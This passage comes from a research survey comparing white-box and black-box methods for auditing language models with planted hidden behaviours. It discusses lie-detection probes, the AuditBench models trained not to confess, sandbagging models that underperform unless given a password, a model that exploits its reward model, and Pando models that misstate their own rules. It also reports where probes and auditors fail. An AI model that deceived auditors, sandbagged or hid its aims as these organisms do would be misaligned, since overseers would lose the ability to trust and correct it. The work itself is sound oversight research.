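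Hollinsworth and colleagues raised the maths model's AUROC to 0.93 by adding an earlier example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation. The scores of all the other model organisms rose too, for example from 0.81 to 0.93 for the model that assumes its user is a woman. The added example may therefore make denials easier to classify in general, so the maths model's higher score is weak evidence for their view that it had lacked the belief.

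### One denial from two models

Questions about a model's own goal differ in subject from questions about other goals, so a detector might respond to the subject rather than to lying. To rule this out, Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared two model organisms that deny the same goal. Both say no when asked whether they are supposed to mention any company in advice about computing infrastructure, but only the Bird Labs model is lying. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts don't show which model is lying.

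The axial probe separated the two models' denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold set in advance, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. It also separated the Bird Labs model's false denials from its true ones almost perfectly. Differences between the two models' weights could explain the first result but not the second, which involves only one model. Together, the two comparisons are good evidence that the probe responds to something about the denied goal itself.

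Here the activations clearly reveal information that is missing from the transcript. But they may not reveal more than the model's output probabilities do, since the self-report logit also reached 0.99 on the Bird Labs model.

When asked about graphics processors, this model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise customers and in none of 159 answers to free users, although the two prompts differ by only one line. The probe flagged almost none of the model's denials to free users, so an auditor who posed only as a free user would miss the goal.

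### Why the two 2026 studies disagree

Cooney and colleagues concluded that probes largely fail to detect lies that models were trained to tell, while Hollinsworth and colleagues found that probes work on most of the same model organisms. Several differences in design contribute to this disagreement.

| | Cooney and colleagues | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model's own honest and instructed false answers about cities | 163,016 transcripts from 28 families, mostly written by other models |
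| What the best probe reads | One token at one layer | Every token of the last exchange at six layers |
| Honest answers for comparison | Unrelated questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age | Denials of other models' goals |
| Main measure | Balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold | AUROC |
| Base models | Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 | Qwen 3.6 |

Some of the apparent gap between the two probes comes from the use of different metrics. The Did-You-Lie probe's balanced accuracy of 0.65 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.75, and only the AUROC is comparable with the axial probe's 0.908.

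For a closer comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues also scored their probe on the seven shared organisms against honest answers to control questions. Its median AUROC was 0.94. Its AUROC was higher than the Did-You-Lie probe's by about 0.17 on the four organisms with AuditBench behaviours and by about 0.12 on the gender models, but about 0.04 lower on the maths model.

They then trained single-layer linear probes on their own data, and these reached medians of 0.74 to 0.86 depending on the layer. Compared with the best of these, the more elaborate probe accounts for roughly half of the improvement from 0.75 to 0.94. Much of the rest may be due to the new training data, the different questions or the restriction to one base model, but the researchers did not separate these effects.

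In this closer comparison, the axial probe also read activations from transcripts that still contained the reasoning, where a language model could have found the hidden belief in the text. On the gender models, the probe averaged 0.95 with the reasoning and about 0.82 in the main test without it. The two tests also used different follow-up questions and honest answers, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from removing the reasoning.

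## Shared tests on models with hidden behaviours

Research teams that choose their own models, questions and thresholds can test similar probes and reach opposite conclusions. A shared test gives every team the same models and rules, so methods that read activations can be compared directly with methods that only ask the model questions. Neither approach does better overall in published comparisons of this kind on things a model conceals or leaves out. There are at least ten of these comparisons, though some reuse the same models.

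### A model that exploited its grader

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and to hide this aim. Four teams that did not know the aim then investigated the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, report that three of the four teams found the aim.

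Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5 acquired the aim. It first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. Some of these, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, are harmless, but others, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor, are not. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

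The three teams' success is weak evidence that reading activations works, because earlier successes on this model depended crucially on access to its training data. Anyone who searches the data for "reward model" quickly finds the Oxford study. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model but failed with one whose training data lacked the Oxford documents. The first autoencoder may have helped mainly by letting the agents search the training data.

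To remove this advantage, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both an NLA and a sparse autoencoder on general text without the Oxford documents. Their auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the model and use various combinations of tools. To succeed, the agent had to do more than list the model's habits; it had to establish that the model knew they exploited known errors in reward models.

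Agents with the NLA found this root cause without any access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the NLA throughout the answer, and read descriptions of the behaviour as a case of known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, and it did not reliably help in any combination of tools. However, the NLA did not significantly increase the number of habits that agents found. On a similar model, introspection adapters revealed some of the habits but never the aim.

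The NLA had some advantages that an auditor might lack. It began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held whatever the model had learned about the Oxford study. An auditor with the weights could also start from a copy, but the sparse autoencoder did not have this advantage. The researchers also placed both tools at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA at a later layer often mentioned particular biases but never reward models, and someone auditing an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

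Agents that could search only the documents from the first stage of training did better than agents that could search all the training data. The agents with full access mostly searched data from the later stages, seemingly because they assumed that bad behaviour comes from those stages.

### Two sandbaggers among five models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team prepare five models and another team work out which of them underperformed on purpose. Two models, Cedar and Oak, did. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on most tasks unless its prompt began with a password. Oak did so only on hacking puzzles. The other three did not underperform on purpose, but the first team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

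The investigators spent up to 160 person-hours on the first phase, in which they could read transcripts, try different prompts and train probes. They classified one of the five models correctly. They put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for each model that was not sandbagging, and named Cedar as the only model fit to deploy. Taylor and colleagues think the rules encouraged exaggerated probabilities, but the investigators also ranked the models incorrectly.

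The models' outputs gave black-box methods little evidence of sandbagging. Cedar had learned to match the smaller model's probabilities for each next token, so it made the same natural-looking mistakes. Prompts meant to bring out a model's full ability raised the scores of innocent models as much as those of sandbaggers. User persona sampling, which worked very well on the gender model, did not produce incriminating answers more often from sandbaggers than from innocent models. In an easier practice game, one of the sandbaggers had learned from the answers of a model told to underperform. It sometimes made obviously intentional errors, and the investigators caught it by reading transcripts.

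Probes did somewhat better. The investigators trained them on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, and the probe scores for Cedar were clearly raised on many tasks. These scores fell when Cedar received its password, but the investigators did not have the password. The probes also reacted to double negatives, and they showed no sign of sandbagging in Oak. So although the probes' warning about Cedar was correct, the investigators had no good reason to trust it.

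In the second phase, the investigators could also train the models. Fine-tuning a sandbagger on a single correct answer from a stronger model restored its full performance on that task. This exposed Cedar and helped to clear one innocent model. It also raised another innocent model's score on a science test by 10 percentage points, so the investigators kept suspecting it. They ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking puzzles, saw no improvement when they trained Oak on other tasks, and wrongly cleared it. A later experiment on the puzzles raised Oak's score by about 35 points. Overall, the investigators were right about two of the five models.

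The most useful method in this game therefore required access to the weights but not reading activations. Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders only after the game and got ambiguous results. For example, the strongest feature in the original Llama model during the tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model was not refusing anything. An investigator could easily have mistaken this for a sign of sandbagging.

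### Fifty-six models that do not confess

AuditBench replaces the human investigators with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the same audit many times. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.3-70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some versions flatter the user in almost every conversation. Others show their behaviour only in certain situations, for example by favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or writing code that passes the given tests without solving the problem.

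The researchers trained four models to show each behaviour. Two learned it from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other two learned it from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it. The models trained on documents often confessed to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained all the models not to confess. To produce the data for this, one AI model tried to extract confessions from another that was playing PRISM-4, and a third rewrote the confessions to remove the admissions. In each pair, one model learned to imitate the rewritten answers. The other learned from the rewritten answers as good examples and the original confessions as bad ones, and it confessed less.

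Llama-3.3-70B confesses even to behaviours it does not have, and most of the models trained on demonstrations did not confess reliably to begin with. Both findings weaken Sheshadri and colleagues' argument, based on the early confessions, that the models know about their hidden behaviours.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always talk to the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. One such tool, prefilling, let it write the first words of the model's answer. Another, text completion, had the model continue a piece of text outside the chat format. Some tools came with a helper model that wrote and ran up to 100 varied prompts at a time. At the end of each audit, the investigator made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It audited each model 16 times with each tool.

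| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Four white-box tools, on average | White-box | 38% to 39% |
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user persona sampling or prefilling alone | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
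| Summaries of automated test conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The four white-box tools in the middle row are sparse autoencoder features, the logit lens, activation oracles, and steering towards the activations of a model that is about to confess. Their average is calculated from the changes that Sheshadri and colleagues report for each kind of model.

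Results differed widely between models around these averages. On document-trained models that had only imitated the rewritten answers, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models that had also learned from bad examples, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Text completion with a helper succeeded on more than 80% of audits of document-trained models, which is unsurprising since these models had learned their behaviour by predicting documents. Judging from its overall rate, it succeeded on only about 31% of audits of models trained on demonstrations. The hardest models to audit were trained on demonstrations and then on good and bad examples, and on these no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 points.

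Introspection adapters complicate the comparison between black-box and white-box tools. Attaching an adapter requires white-box access to the model's weights, but the investigator then reads the model's own answer, as with a black-box tool. The adapter's 59% success rate on these models comes from a separate experiment by Shenoy and colleagues, so its one-point lead over text completion is not evidence that it works better.

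### Evidence that an agent does not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. They collected each tool's output on fixed prompts and had a language model guess the hidden behaviour from that output. Some tools that did well in this test did not help the investigator, a discrepancy the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent often hardly used the tool. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion without a helper model, the agent never tried it. When it had prefilling, it often began the audited model's answer with words that model would probably have produced anyway, which reveals little. A helper model fixes this by writing the varied prompts.

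A tool can also distract the agent from questions that would have worked. Agents that read summaries of automated test conversations asked the model about a third as many questions of their own as agents without summaries, and half of them followed up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Agents with summaries found the habit of deferring to users more often (41 of 64 audits against 17), but found the concern for animal welfare less often (37 against 60). Steering models towards honesty made them report faults they did not have, and the agents pursued these reports.

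Even good evidence may not suggest the right hypothesis. One model had learned to write code that passes only the given tests, and its sparse autoencoder features referred to the input and output formats of programming competitions. The connection is obvious to someone who already knows the answer, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

White-box tools also clearly helped in some cases. On one model sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits by conversation alone, 8 with sparse autoencoder features and 14 with activation oracles, but prefilling or text completion with a helper succeeded in 15. On the model that gives Anthropic's researchers only praise, no white-box tool helped, but user persona sampling with a helper revealed the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, because the model wrote user messages that mentioned working at Anthropic.

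### Models that explain their rule, hide it or misstate it

An investigator using a white-box tool may do well only because the model would have given the same information if asked. To control for this, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small Gemma models for *Pando* to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Each model follows its own hidden rule based on one to four of the facts. A third of the models explain their rule correctly when asked, a third never learned to explain it, and a third confidently give a false rule based on other facts.

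Let $D$ be a set of example decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the output of a white-box tool, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what the tool can add to the accuracy of the best possible predictor:

$$\text{gain in accuracy} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

If the examples and the explanation already settle the decision, the right-hand side is zero and no tool can help.

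In the experiment, an AI agent saw ten random decisions by a model, sometimes with one more source of information, and predicted the model's other decisions. The table gives the agent's accuracy.

| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation learned | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
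| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |

Asking the model was the best method when it answered truthfully, but made results slightly worse when it did not. Relevance patching, which traces a decision back to the parts of the input that caused it, gave a modest improvement in every column. The sparse autoencoder and the logit lens gave none. Zhong and colleagues found out why by comparing the scores each tool gave to each fact. Whether a fact was part of the rule explained more than half of the variation in scores from relevance patching, but about 2% in scores from the logit lens. Most of the explainable variation in the logit lens scores depended on which fact was being scored. For example, the logit lens showed that the model had read the car's colour whether or not colour mattered to the decision.

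The white-box advantage in Pando is fragile, though. A simple program that lists the decision trees consistent with the ten examples and takes a vote among their predictions scored 78.5% on the models with false explanations, almost the same as relevance patching. However, the program was built with knowledge of the form the rules take. The agent also could not choose its examples. If it could have changed one fact at a time, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with loan applications, it could have learned which facts matter without looking inside the model.

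The models' training may also have affected the results. Wang and colleagues trained new versions of 80 models that had never learned to explain themselves, using pairs of better and worse answers. The new versions recovered much of the conversational ability that the originals had lost. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered most, so it may have failed in Pando partly because the original training had damaged the models.

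Wang and colleagues also built a test closer to real use. They trained 163 versions of a Llama model, each with one of three medical biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or giving Asian patients low doses. An AI auditor found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three white-box tools helped with the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made the auditor worse at finding the age bias. Auditing by questions alone worked better the more openly a model's written reasoning used the bias (a correlation of 0.79), as we would expect if biases are hard to find mainly because models don't report them.

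### Ten comparisons side by side

The table also includes the secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues, the censored models of Casademunt and colleagues, and the 13 models of Cooney and colleagues that state a belief only in their reasoning. It also includes two tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues. One covers eight models with hidden goals. In the other, AI agents carry out a secret task alongside an ordinary one, and monitors try to detect the secret task from the agents' actions, without seeing their reasoning or instructions.

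| What the model hides | How researchers know | Best black-box result | Best white-box result | Self-report baseline | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting its grader | Training documents | Worse than with an NLA | NLA finds the aim without training data | Conversation only | No |
| Sandbagging | Password restores performance | 1 of 5 models right, with little use of probes | Probes point to 1 of 2 sandbaggers; fine-tuning gets 2 of 5 right | Conversation only | Models, some transcripts |
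| 14 behaviours (AuditBench) | Training, then behavioural tests | 58.0% | 59% with an adapter, 44% from activations | Confession rates | Models and data |
| Decision rules (Pando), false explanations | Training on a known rule | 78.5% | 78.7% | Model's explanation | Models and code |
| Medical biases | Training, then paired cases | Varies with the bias | Helps with race, mixed elsewhere | None | Models and data |
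| Word, coded instruction, gender | Training | 42%, 97%, 98% | 85%, 59%, 87% | Direct question | Models |
| Censored facts | Facts from an uncensored model | AUROC 0.70 to 0.96 on Qwen3.5 | AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model | Self-report logit | Models |
| Beliefs stated only in reasoning | Reasoning text | Balanced accuracy 0.82 | Balanced accuracy 0.65 | None | Models |
| Eight hidden goals | Training, mostly with reasoning text | AUROC 0.913 | AUROC 0.94 | Self-report logit | Seven of eight models |
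| Secret tasks | Agents' instructions | AUROC 0.977 | AUROC 0.987 | Self-report logit | Partly |

White-box methods clearly outperform black-box methods on the grader, the secret word and the censored facts, but do clearly worse on the coded instruction, the user's gender and the beliefs stated in reasoning, where the judge could read the reasoning. Most of the other differences are small or depend on which tools one counts. The AUROC gap on the secret tasks is small, but at a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the agents' harmful steps than an outside judge did.

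Eight of the ten tests use traits that researchers trained into a model, and in a ninth the researchers put the secret task in the prompt. The tenth uses censored models, which their developers trained to hide things for reasons unrelated to research. No test in the table involves a goal or belief that arose unintentionally. Nearly all the tests concern lasting traits rather than temporary states. The table omits models' unspoken suspicion that they are being tested, because the researchers who built labelled examples of it compared only methods that read activations.

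The tests in the ten rows are less independent than they look. Seven of the eight models with hidden goals are also among the 13 that state a belief in their reasoning, and four of those seven have behaviours taken from AuditBench. The two sandbaggers, the main AuditBench models and the model with the coded instruction are all based on Llama-3.3-70B. A quirk of that model, such as its tendency to confess falsely, could therefore affect several results at once. Only Hollinsworth and colleagues used the self-report logit, which needs the fewest resources of the serious alternatives to a probe.

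### What a fair benchmark needs

A fair benchmark needs to include some models without the behaviours that investigators are looking for. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, and the investigator gets ten guesses. An agent that knew the list of 14 behaviours could name the same ten every time and score 71% without examining any model. The sandbagging game included models that had strange habits but were not sandbagging, and false positives were the investigators' main problem.

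Comparisons of black-box and white-box tools should give both the same amount of help. In AuditBench, text completion was useless to the agent on its own but became the best black-box tool once a helper model wrote the prompts. A study that tested only the plain version would have badly underestimated it. Three white-box tools, the oracle, the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder, were limited to activations from the same 50 general prompts, and the agent could not choose others. A model that treats Anthropic's researchers differently may not represent this behaviour when nobody mentions Anthropic. A helper model could have written prompts for these tools too.

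The black-box baselines should include the self-report logit, several phrasings of the question, and a text-only control given the same labelled examples as the probe. Without these, an apparent advantage of reading activations may come from a badly worded question or from the extra training. Tools that produce descriptions also need a run without activations, to show how often they guess correctly.

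Pando's three kinds of explanation are worth copying in other tests. Asking models about their behaviour will outperform other methods if every model in a benchmark answers truthfully, but not if every model has learned to mislead. Deliberately varying how truthfully the models answer shows where the ranking of methods changes.

The models should differ in how they were trained to hide something, since the white-box tools in AuditBench helped with models trained one way and did harm with models trained another way. Researchers should also check that training has not damaged the models or made them too easy to read, but fixing one problem can make another worse. Cywiński and colleagues added ordinary conversation to their training data to make activations more realistic. Wang and colleagues found that adding such conversation when training the medical models made their written reasoning easier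 to tell apart from the original model's in all six comparisons.

Researchers should choose their tools, layers and thresholds before they see the test models. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 models that are among the 56 they report on. None of the 12 had learned from bad examples, and the white-box tools did worse than plain conversation on the models that had. This may be a coincidence, but tuning on a separate set of models would rule it out.

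A benchmark should score each tool's raw output as well as the investigator's conclusion. A better investigator may find an answer that the first one missed in the output, but if the answer isn't there, the tool has to improve.

The hardest requirement is to include concealed states that nobody planted. Developers occasionally find one and explain it, as Anthropic did with the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that replied in Russian. A developer could keep such a version and let outside researchers try their methods on it before publishing the explanation. This would test the methods on a natural case whose answer the developer already knows.
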